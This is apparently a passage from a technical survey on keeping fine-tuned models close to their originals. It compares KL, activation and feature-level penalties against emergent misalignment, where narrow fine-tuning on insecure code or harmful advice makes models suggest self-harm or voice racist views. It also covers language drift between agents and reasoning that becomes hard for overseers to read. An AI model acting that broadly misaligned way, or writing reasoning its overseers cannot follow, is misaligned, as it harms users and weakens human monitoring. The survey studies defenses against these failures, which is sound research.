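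In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that an idealized form of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that any mixture of two possible models is also a possible model (convexity), which real networks don't guarantee. They also trained dozens of models, without a KL penalty, on mathematics, chemistry questions, tool use and a robot task. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it, most sharply after training on mathematics.

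They then looked for a measurement that predicts this forgetting. In a small test, they trained a simple network to recognize digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. The KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the base model's outputs, explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. This form of the divergence rises steeply when a model stops giving answers it used to give. The divergence averaged over the trained model's outputs explained 93 percent, total variation distance 80 percent, and changes in activations or weights between 34 and 58 percent. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71 percent. Lambert quotes the 96 percent figure, which comes from the small test.

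Forgetting depended less on the training method than on the answers used for training. In the small test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirms the main finding but not the whole explanation. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points. Loss is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests, so a negative loss is an improvement.

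| Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They conclude that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from training on answers the current model has just written. KL divergence was also not consistently linked to forgetting in their experiments.

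One of their results is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Shenfeld and colleagues' account. Supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers should move it toward the closest model that is always correct, yet it caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain. This may be because the set of sampled answers was finite, and a model that memorizes those answers moves further than one that learns the full range. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the problem.

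The tendency to stay close also depends on how the model stores knowledge. Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves. When a single curve had to cover both old and new knowledge, the stand-in for reinforcement learning lost more of the old knowledge than the stand-in for supervised fine-tuning (0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1). When old and new knowledge had separate curves, the stand-in for supervised fine-tuning lost more.

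The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how far a model has moved. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 percent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Much of this difference comes from rounding, because the usual number format can't record very small changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues used a more precise format, training left no weights unchanged, but performance stayed the same.

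A strong correlation between KL divergence and forgetting also does not establish a bound. The models in these experiments learned mathematics, chemistry and similar skills, and the tests measured how well they kept other abilities. Training on a reward that favored a rare harmful behavior would push a model toward changes that ordinary training does not encourage. Such changes can occur even when the KL divergence is small, and tests of general knowledge or programming might not detect them.

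## Output distance and activation distance in fine-tuning on harmful advice

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand harmful answers of one kind can change how it behaves on almost any subject. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment* when they trained language models to insert security holes into code that users had asked for. The models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, they suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views. Emergent misalignment is this broad harmful behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. It suits a test of closeness constraints because researchers can measure the behavior trained by the examples separately from the behavior that should have stayed the same.

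It is also a practical problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, since the customer's data may not look dangerous. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several defenses that such a company could build into training. One keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model, and another keeps its activations close to the original's.

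### Two penalties on the same data

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on four datasets. One contained insecure code, and the others contained subtly harmful advice on legal, medical and security questions. Each training run used 5,400 examples. The ordinary training loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the example answers, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token. The two defenses add a penalty to it:

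- KL penalty: loss + λ · KL(trained model‖reference model)
- LDIFS: loss + λ · ‖a − a₀‖₂²

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a is a vector that joins the activations at every fifth layer for all tokens. a₀ is the same vector for the original model on the same text. LDIFS stands for "L2 distance in feature space". Both penalties compare the models on the fine-tuning examples, not on the trained model's own answers.

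To measure semantic drift, Kaczér and colleagues asked the models 24 open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, which was 0.1 percent before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | No penalty | KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | LDIFS, λ = 1.0 |
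|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% |
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

The KL penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment, while LDIFS removed almost none. The KL penalty also made the answers more coherent, so misalignment didn't fall merely because harmful answers became nonsense and were no longer counted. The penalty worked about as well on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, where it cut misalignment from 40.8 to 5.8 percent after training on legal advice.

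Each figure comes from a single training run and a single model judge. For legal advice with the KL penalty, Kaczér and colleagues report 2.2 percent in one table and 3.0 percent in another, so differences of a point or so mean little. The changes under LDIFS are about that small, between −1.8 and +1.5 points. The KL penalty's reductions on the three advice datasets, between 18 and 24 points, are much too large to dismiss this way.

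No theorem guaranteed this success. The two-outcome inequality limits how much a behavior can change only on prompts where the divergence is small, but the penalty applied to harmful-advice examples and the test used unrelated questions. The protection carried over because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, which is also why the misalignment spread.

### The cost to wanted learning

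The narrow task in this experiment is harmful, but it stands in for whatever a customer wants the model to learn, so a good defense would still let the model learn it. Kaczér and colleagues therefore also counted misaligned answers to held-out questions from the training domain. They tried five coefficients for each penalty. The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets.

| Coefficient | KL: general misalignment | KL: narrow task | LDIFS: general misalignment | LDIFS: narrow task |
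|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 19.5 | 36.0 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 | 19.1 | 36.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 18.6 | 36.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 18.8 | 36.0 |

The KL penalty is somewhat selective in suppressing general misalignment. At a coefficient of 0.03, general misalignment falls by 43 percent and the narrow behavior by only 4 percent. At 0.1 the protection becomes strong, but nearly half of the narrow behavior is lost, and at 0.3 the model learns little. The exception is code, where a coefficient of 0.03 cuts general misalignment from 4.0 to 0.5 percent and leaves the narrow behavior almost unchanged.

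The KL penalty interfered more with learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic in which the operators had new meanings. In one version, plus means times and times means plus, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on three such versions from at most 1 percent to between 30 and 38 percent. With the KL penalty at 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0 to 1 percent. The penalty did no harm when the operators kept their usual meanings.

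A simple calculation shows how a KL penalty can block a lesson like this. Suppose that the reference model gives the newly correct token a probability of q, and that both terms of the loss are averages per token. The best achievable probability p then minimizes

−ln p + λ · [ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

For q = one in a million, the optimum is about 69 percent at λ = 0.1, 9 percent at λ = 1 and 1 percent at λ = 10. By this calculation, a coefficient of 0.1 should have weakened the learning of the new operators without preventing it. Perhaps training ended well short of the optimum, or the penalty was stronger than its coefficient suggests, which would happen if the software averaged the ordinary loss over tokens but summed the divergence. The coefficient alone is therefore a poor guide to how tight a constraint is.

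How much the penalty hinders learning also depends on q. At λ = 1, a token with a probability of 5 percent under the reference model can still reach 40 percent. This may be why the penalty did not visibly hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The answers are phrases from the text, so the reference model probably assigns them a reasonably high probability once it has learned the format. Accuracy rose from 0 to 41.6 percent without a penalty and to 44.6 percent with the KL penalty, again in single runs.

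Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, where it already solved 66.3 percent of the problems. Averaged over three runs, accuracy reached 90.7 percent without a KL penalty and 87.7 percent with a coefficient of 0.1. This three-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Stronger penalties clearly reduced accuracy, to 78.3 percent at a coefficient of 0.3 and 61.3 percent at 1.0, which is lower than before training.

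### Why the activation penalty had no effect

LDIFS had worked well on image models, for which Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues designed it in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). In one test, they fine-tuned CLIP, which matches images with text, to read house numbers, then measured how well a simple classifier could use CLIP's activations to recognize images in eight other datasets. Average accuracy on those datasets fell by 8.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by 0.3 points with LDIFS. Accuracy on house numbers was 97.5 percent without LDIFS and 97.0 percent with it.

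LDIFS may have failed on harmful advice because its coefficient was too small. In the table of coefficients above, a hundredfold increase changed neither the general misalignment nor the narrow behavior. A penalty strong enough to hold the activations in place should also have interfered with the narrow task, as the KL penalty did. Kaczér and colleagues interpreted this as insensitivity to the coefficient and used the largest value they had tried, 1.0. Mukhoti and colleagues, who scaled each layer's activations to a length of 1, had searched up to 100 and settled on 10. The right coefficient depends on the units of the distance, so neither number carries over directly to another model, but the search on harmful advice probably stopped too early.

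Another explanation is that the harmful change lies in a few directions of the latent space, while LDIFS weights all directions equally. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations by 10 units in harmless directions and by 1 unit in a harmful one. The squared distance is 101, of which the harmful direction contributes 1. Any limit loose enough to permit the harmless movement would also permit the harmful one.

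This is a good reason to expect a poor trade-off from LDIFS, but it doesn't explain why the columns are flat. If the ordinary loss falls in proportion to the movement in each direction, a squared penalty shrinks every movement by the same factor, and doubling the coefficient halves them all. General misalignment and the narrow behavior would then decline together, but neither did. The results are consistent with a penalty that was too weak to matter, or one that the model could bypass by changing the layers after the last penalized one. They don't show how an activation penalty performs when it constrains the model. To find out, researchers would need to measure how far the activations moved with and without the penalty, but the sweep lists only misalignment and incoherence.

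The choice of texts is a less likely explanation. The KL penalty used the same examples and did protect behavior on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in similar ways on training and evaluation prompts, with moderate to high overlap. A penalty that limited the shift on the training examples should therefore have limited much of it elsewhere.

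### Penalties on a few directions

Other experiments support the idea that a few directions carry much of the harmful change. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* extracted one direction from the activations of a misaligned Qwen model. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and removing it from the misaligned model nearly eliminated them. The same direction also worked on models fine-tuned on other datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions from the activations at every step of fine-tuning. Broad misalignment was 0.0 percent, compared with 27.5 percent when the same number of random directions was removed. Removing the directions from the weight updates instead had no effect.

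Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, turned this idea into a closeness constraint. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any given word. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on bad financial advice and noted which features changed most. From these they selected features that could both produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. The final set had 20 features. They then fine-tuned the original model again, this time with the penalty

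λ · Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the strength of feature k in the trained model and zₖ⁰ its strength in the original. For features that weaken as misalignment grows, the difference has the opposite sign. The penalty ignores all other features, and it ignores changes that lead away from misalignment.

Without the penalty, 40 percent of answers to general questions were misaligned. A penalty coefficient of 1,000 reduced this to 21 percent, and 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty avoided most of the incoherence. The 20 features from financial advice also worked for six other datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code. Across these six, a coefficient of 13,000 cut general misalignment by 93 percent on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by 4 percent and incoherence rose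 by 2.7 points. Penalizing random features, or those that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their method with a KL penalty at various strengths. Their method removed more of the general misalignment for a similar loss on the narrow task. Finding the features requires training a misaligned model first, but given the transfer between datasets, this may not be necessary for every new task.

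These results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties or with the later layers frozen. To find the source, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. This removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer, but in directions that the 20 features didn't cover. A new search found more such features, and adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

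If a constraint covers only a few directions, training can still produce harmful changes along others. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a single layer, but directions extracted from that layer only partly reproduced the effect. A few directions can describe most of the harmful change in one training run without covering every harmful change the network could learn.

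### The general solution needs a smaller change

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why misalignment tends to return. A model can fit a set of harmful medical answers by learning to give harmful advice either in general or only about medicine. The general solution requires a smaller change to the model's weights, because the narrow one must also separate medical questions from all others. Ordinary training therefore tends to find the general solution.

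According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of this work, a KL penalty let the model learn the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned, but the model fit the training data less well than a broadly misaligned one did. After a brief period of further training without the penalty, the misalignment became general again. A company that used such a penalty could therefore lose the protection if someone fine-tuned the model further without it.

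Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution without a penalty by varying the learning schedule, which sets how large the updates are during training. Among the runs that learned the task well, none had better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The search covered one fine-tuning task, so it doesn't rule out such a solution, but the result is consistent with the view that training rarely reaches one by chance.

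Soligo and colleagues' result implies that a norm bound on weight changes could favor broad misalignment. Suppose that, for an equally good fit to the data, the general solution requires a weight change of length 2 and the narrow one a change of length 3. A limit of 2.5 would permit only the general solution, so training could fit the data well only by making the model broadly misaligned. A tighter limit might prevent both solutions, but it would then prevent the wanted learning too.

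Kaczér and colleagues also tried SafeLoRA, a more selective constraint on weights. After training, it compares each part of the weight change with the weight difference between the chat model and its version before chat training. If their directions differ enough, it keeps only the component of the change that fits the chat-training difference. With SafeLoRA, an average of 10.8 percent of general answers and 20.5 percent of narrow-task answers were misaligned across the four datasets. The KL penalty at 0.1 produced about as much misalignment on the narrow task but reduced general misalignment to less than 2 percent.

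### Safe examples instead of a distance

Another defense, which Kaczér and colleagues call interleaving, mixes ordinary, harmless questions and good answers into the harmful training data, without using an explicit distance. Adding 5 percent extra data means adding about 270 examples. They also tested a version that uses several misaligned models to help select the safe examples and leaves out refusals. In another version, the original model writes the safe answers. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

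| Defense | General misalignment | Incoherent general answers | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| 5% safe examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| 5% selected safe examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| 5% safe answers by the original model | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |

Safe examples gave about as much protection as the KL penalty and left the narrow behavior intact. They also let the model learn the redefined operators about as well as ordinary fine-tuning did. But they improved coherence little or not at all, while the KL penalty improved it greatly. On the larger model, mixing in 5 percent safe examples was sometimes not enough. After training on medical advice with that share, 11.3 percent of the model's general answers were misaligned, compared with 2.5 percent under the KL penalty. Raising the share to 50 percent reduced misaligned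 answers to 1.3 percent.

Some of this protection could depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on answer length. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The comparison between the KL penalty and LDIFS is less exposed to this problem because both used the same training data.

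Safe examples also failed in another test of about the same size. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harmful medical advice. Mixing in about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers slightly reduced general alignment. Giving these answers more weight improved alignment but worsened performance on the narrow task. A larger and more varied set of safe examples worked better, so variety may explain part of the difference from Kaczér and colleagues' results. Azarbal and colleagues also scored answers much more strictly than Kaczér and colleagues, counting any answer below 80 out of 100 as misaligned rather than using a cutoff of 30.

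Azarbal and colleagues made better use of the same 300 examples with a KL penalty. They applied it to the safe examples instead of the harmful ones, which kept the model close to the original on questions where its behavior wasn't supposed to change. Together with a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers, the penalty gave the best combination of general alignment and narrow learning, which improved further with longer training.

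There is less difference between safe examples and a KL penalty than the names suggest. With Q as the reference model and P as the trained model, the divergence averaged over the reference model's outputs is

KL(Q‖P) = −Σ Q(x) · ln P(x) + Σ Q(x) · ln Q(x)

Training can't affect the second sum. The first is the ordinary training loss on answers that the reference model wrote. Mixing in the original model's own answers is therefore a KL penalty in this direction, estimated from samples. It differs from the penalty in Kaczér and colleagues' main experiment in the choice of prompts. Their penalty opposed change on the examples that the model was supposed to learn from, while interleaving the original model's answers opposes change only on other questions. This is probably why interleaving reduced the narrow behavior so little.

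The same choice can make an activation penalty useful. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors, in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model got better at mathematics but also began to agree with users who were wrong. To limit this, they penalized the squared change in activations at every layer, measured on examples of the assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. This gave promising results, as did a KL penalty on the same examples. The results varied widely across six runs, so they don't establish which penalty is better.

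Keeping a model close to the original on selected prompts mainly protects its behavior on similar prompts. Azarbal and colleagues found that only corrections of errors about greatest common divisors, and not examples on more distant subjects, could stop the model from agreeing with such errors. A developer who uses this kind of constraint therefore has to anticipate which subjects the harmful change will reach, which nobody had done when emergent misalignment was discovered.

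## Translation agents that were kept close to English

Two AI agents that earn a shared reward by passing messages are not directly rewarded for preserving the messages' ordinary meaning. If they begin with English, they can gradually turn it into a private code. A rule that keeps the messages close to English may still allow this if it measures only how much they look like English. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this drift in two small translation networks. They chose a task for which people had already written the correct English, so they could compare each message with it.

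### From French to German through English

Agent A translated French into English, and agent B translated A's English into German. Both had first learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. Lee and colleagues then trained them together on photograph captions that exist in all three languages. B learned to produce the correct German caption from A's message. A learned by reinforcement learning, with the log probability that B gave to the correct German caption as its reward. The researchers used the English captions only for evaluation. Because the reward did not encourage A to end its sentences and A tended to repeat words, they capped each message at the length of the French source.

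They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score measures success at the task, and a fall in the English score indicates drift. The last four rows of the table are averages over three runs. A range in a row covers four language models.

| Training on captions | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
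| Only B | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, reward for matching the picture | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, reward for likely English | 21.6 to 25.1 | 26.9 to 27.7 |
| Both, with both rewards | 23.7 to 26.2 | 27.8 to 28.1 |

Most of the unconstrained improvement in German didn't require drift. Training B alone raised the German score by 6.1 points, and letting A change freely added only 2.1 more, while the English score fell by more than half. Adding the constraints improved both the German and the English. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by limiting the agents to a smaller and more stable set of languages. B was also first trained on English, so English was probably easier for it to translate than A's drifted output.

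For a picture of a child on a rock, an unconstrained agent A sent "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and agent B translated this into correct German for a child sitting on a rock. Of 35 captions whose English version contained "child", this model used "punk" in 15, although no training text linked the two words. BLEU would also penalize a harmless paraphrase such as "toddler", so the 15-point fall in BLEU combines changed meanings, broken grammar and different wording.

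### What a reward for likely English constrains

The reward for likely English adds β · ln L(m) to A's reward, where L(m) is the probability that a separate language model gives to message m. Because L doesn't depend on the French sentence, the term measures whether m is plausible English, but not whether it means the same as the source. In Lee and colleagues' example, an agent with only this constraint could send "democracy is a political system" to mean "2 elephants and 1 lion", provided that its partner had learned to read it that way.

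A can get a perfect score on this term even if every message is wrong. Suppose A has 1,000 pictures to describe, each with its own caption, and swaps the captions so that every picture gets another picture's caption. The set of messages is the same as before, so their average likelihood is unchanged. B can learn the new assignment and still produce perfect German.

The likelihood reward also differs from a KL penalty. If P is the distribution of A's messages, the average of ln L(m) is

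Σ P(m) · ln L(m) = −KL(P‖L) − H(P)

where H(P) = −Σ P(m) · ln P(m) is the entropy, a measure of variety. Maximizing likelihood therefore keeps A close to L but also discourages variety. Lee and colleagues included a separate bonus for entropy, which counteracts this, but the messages still became less varied. On the development captions, A used 2,867 different tokens before joint training, 3,197 after unconstrained training and 2,438 with the likelihood reward. It also overused quotation marks, which are common in the texts that train language models but rare in captions.

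The next table gives the percentage of words in the correct English that A also produced, measured on the translated talks.

| Training | "to" | Determiners, such as "the" | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 36 | 57 | 38 | 17 | 32 |
| Likely English | 84 | 72 | 39 | 18 | 21 |
| Likely English and picture match | 88 | 74 | 43 | 26 | 33 |

The likelihood reward restored many of the grammatical words but hardly any nouns or verbs, and adjectives became rarer. With this reward, the message for a caption about an old man in a black jacket left out "black", and so did B's German translation.

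The picture match uses a network trained to pair images with captions, so it depends on what the message should convey. Adding it to the likelihood reward raised the English score by 1.1 to 2.0 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs, but the score rose with all four language models. Lee and colleagues also found no swapped words like "punk" under the combined rewards. Messages from agents trained for likelihood alone were slightly more probable as English but further from the correct captions than messages from agents trained with both rewards.

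A KL penalty toward the original translator would constrain meaning more directly, because that translator's probabilities depend on the French. Suppose the original translator gives the correct English for a certain sentence a probability of 0.1 and "a dog runs on the grass" a probability of 10⁻¹², while L gives both the same probability. The likelihood reward is then the same for both messages, but the KL penalty is 2.3 nats for always sending the correct one and 27.6 for always sending the one about the dog. Lee and colleagues didn't try this penalty, but training only B is its limiting case, where the penalty is so strong that A can't change. The English score then stays at 27.2, and A also keeps its original mistakes.

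### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested a KL penalty of this conditional kind. In their game, a speaker describes one of two clip-art scenes, and a listener has to work out which scene it means. The speaker started as a network trained to write captions, and the penalty kept it close to that network's captions for the same picture. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

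- Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. They measure it by a message's log probability under a general language model.
- Semantic drift is a loss of fit between the message and the picture. They measure it by the log probability under a model that also receives the picture, and by overlap with human captions.
- Pragmatic drift is a difference between how a person interprets the message and the interpretation that the speaker relies on. They estimate it by comparing the listener's success with that of people.

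The table shows the results for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would succeed half the time.

| Measure | Caption network | Game training, no KL penalty | Game training with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability as English | −8.6 | −442.0 | −11.8 |
| Log probability given the picture | −7.7 | −279.6 | −10.8 |
| Three-word phrases shared with human captions | 30% | 0% | 22% |
| Success with the trained listener | 77% | 82% | 79% |
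| Success with people | 78% | 62% | 69% |

By these measures, the KL penalty prevented most of the structural and semantic drift. However, the penalty controls a quantity close to the log probability given the picture, so success with people is a more independent test. The penalty cut the gap in success between the trained listener and people from 20 points to 10, but people still understood the speaker less well than before it played the game. When Lazaridou and colleagues instead took the reward from a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, success with people rose to 75 percent, still slightly below the original 78.

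Lazaridou and colleagues got better results with a stricter constraint. They froze the caption network, drew 20 captions from it for each picture and trained the speaker only to choose among them. As in best-of-n sampling, no caption can become more than 20 times as likely as before. The best speaker of this kind succeeded with human listeners 86 percent of the time. The method needs at least one useful caption among the 20, and the researchers expect it to do poorly with general language models, whose samples often don't fit the situation.

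Pragmatic drift can occur even if every message is fluent and true. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. When they trained only this choice, the listener picked the target 88 percent of the time and people did so 92 percent of the time. When they also trained the networks that process pictures for the speaker and listener, the listener's success rose to 96 percent, while people's fell to 88. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. The sentence had apparently gained an extra meaning for the two agents, such as a hat of a particular color. Requiring messages to be fluent and true can't prevent this. The fall in people's success was small, however, at about twice the sampling error if each figure comes from 400 guesses,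 as in the main comparison.

### One executor for several tasks

Varied tasks can stabilize meaning without any closeness constraint, as Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, prove for a simple game. An instructor observes a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". An executor then pushes one of two buttons. The agents earn 1 point for red after a triangle or blue after a square. Let i be the probability that the instructor names the right button and e the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The average reward is

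i · e + (1 − i) · (1 − e)

This equals 1 if both probabilities are 1, but also if both are 0, so that each message means its opposite. Gradual training changes i at a rate of 2e − 1 and e at a rate of 2i − 1. The quantity i + e − 1 therefore changes at a rate of twice its own value and never changes sign. If i + e starts below 1, both probabilities fall to 0. For example, an executor that starts with mostly correct meanings (e = 0.6) ends up reversing them if the instructor starts at i = 0.3.

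Jacob and colleagues then add a second task, in which the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. It has its own instructor but shares the executor. Let i₁ and i₂ be the probabilities that the two instructors follow the first task's pattern, which is wrong in the second task. Training now changes e at a rate of i₁ − i₂. If the instructors start out the same, e doesn't change at first. As long as e is above one half, i₁ rises and i₂ falls, so e then rises and eventually reaches 1. The drift disappears wherever the two instructors start.

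The equal start matters because it makes one instructor right exactly as often as the other is wrong, so their errors cancel. Under the same equations, instructors that start at i₁ = 0.3 and i₂ = 0.7 are each right only 30 percent of the time, and they would teach an executor at 0.6 to reverse its meanings. The proof also covers only agents that each have a single adjustable number.

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks in a strategy game where an instructor chooses among 500 common human instructions and an executor commands the units. Every message was therefore a human sentence, and only its meaning could drift. The executors first learned from human games. Some then trained to win under the original rules, and others trained under three sets of rules that changed which units were strong against which. Each set of rules had its own instructor.

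An executor that has kept the ordinary meanings should also work with an unfamiliar instructor. Paired with an instructor trained only on human games, the single-task executor won 48.4 percent of games and the multitask executor won 60.7 percent. But the multitask executor had played three times as many games in training. When the single-task executor was trained on as many games, the multitask executor's lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points. In three similar tests with other instructors and rules, the multitask executor led by 2.4 to 4.2 points after equal training.

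Jacob and colleagues also measured the probability that an executor built a different unit from the one named. Summed over the unit types, these probabilities were 2.98 for single-task training and 1.98 for multitask training, so drift fell by about a third. Under the original rules, spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an executor could win more often by taking "swordman" to mean "spearman". With several sets of rules, the same misreading is less likely to help in all of them.

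### Readability of model reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and reinforcement learning often scores only the answer. The steps are then much like A's English, since they have to help the model produce the answer but don't have to be useful to a human reader. This matters for safety because developers read a model's reasoning to anticipate what it will do.

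Sullivan and Koller prove that training on answers alone allows unlimited drift, measured by the KL divergence between human language and the model. In their proof, a model moves step by step toward always writing the least humanlike reasoning followed by the right answer. The reward never falls, because it doesn't depend on the reasoning. Drift has a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, because the examples include the reasoning.

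These theorems are weaker evidence about readability than they may appear. Their measure assigns infinite drift even to a model that always writes the same perfectly clear solution, and the limit on drift for supervised fine-tuning can be enormous. An ordinary KL budget wouldn't bound the measure either, because it averages over the trained model's outputs and so only lightly penalizes dropping a solution that people sometimes write.

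Their experiment measures readability more directly. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty. Three other models then received part of each solution, without the problem, and guessed which answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the solutions from reinforcement learning were harder to follow, even in a comparison at similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, which fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift arises when a model has to learn something new.

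Results from three small models aren't enough to settle this. The supervised models also imitated the dataset's own solutions, whose style the readers may have known from their training. But meanings did change in some solutions. In a problem about a dog groomer who charges $100 and offers a discount, the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning called the $100 "the cost of the dog" and still reached the correct price of $70. Models from separate reinforcement learning runs of Llama or Gemma also had more trouble following each other's solutions than models from separate supervised runs did, so the reinforcement learning runs had probably drifted in different directions.

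Larger models can be hard to follow too. In a forum discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, one commenter quotes OpenAI's o3 model as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and likens this to language drift, while another compares such reasoning to private notes. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two weaker models partial solutions from 12 open reasoning models. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in accuracy but 11th in helpfulness, while Kimi K2 ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. However, reasoning can fail this test because it skips steps, even if every word keeps its meaning, and the models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning.

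Evidence on whether a KL penalty keeps reasoning readable is mostly indirect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the method used to train DeepSeek's R1 model includes such a penalty. The related model R1-Zero still mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so the penalty apparently wasn't enough. But Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, which needn't change the meaning.

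DeepSeek's developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this reward kept the language of the reasoning consistent, whereas consistency gradually declined without it. With the reward, performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. Like the reward for likely English, this one depends on the form of the text, so it would not detect English words used with new meanings.

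Other developers have dropped the KL penalty because it slowed learning. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors, and the model began to produce nonsensical and repetitive text. With a KL penalty of β = 0.001, the reward leveled off early. Strictly limiting the size of each update worked better. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar result from the Skywork-OR1 project, where the penalty kept the model so close to its reference that its competition mathematics scores stopped improving. The Light-R1 and Logic-RL projects kept the penalty and still reported large gains. These comparisons concern task performance and don't show how much readability a given penalty preserves.

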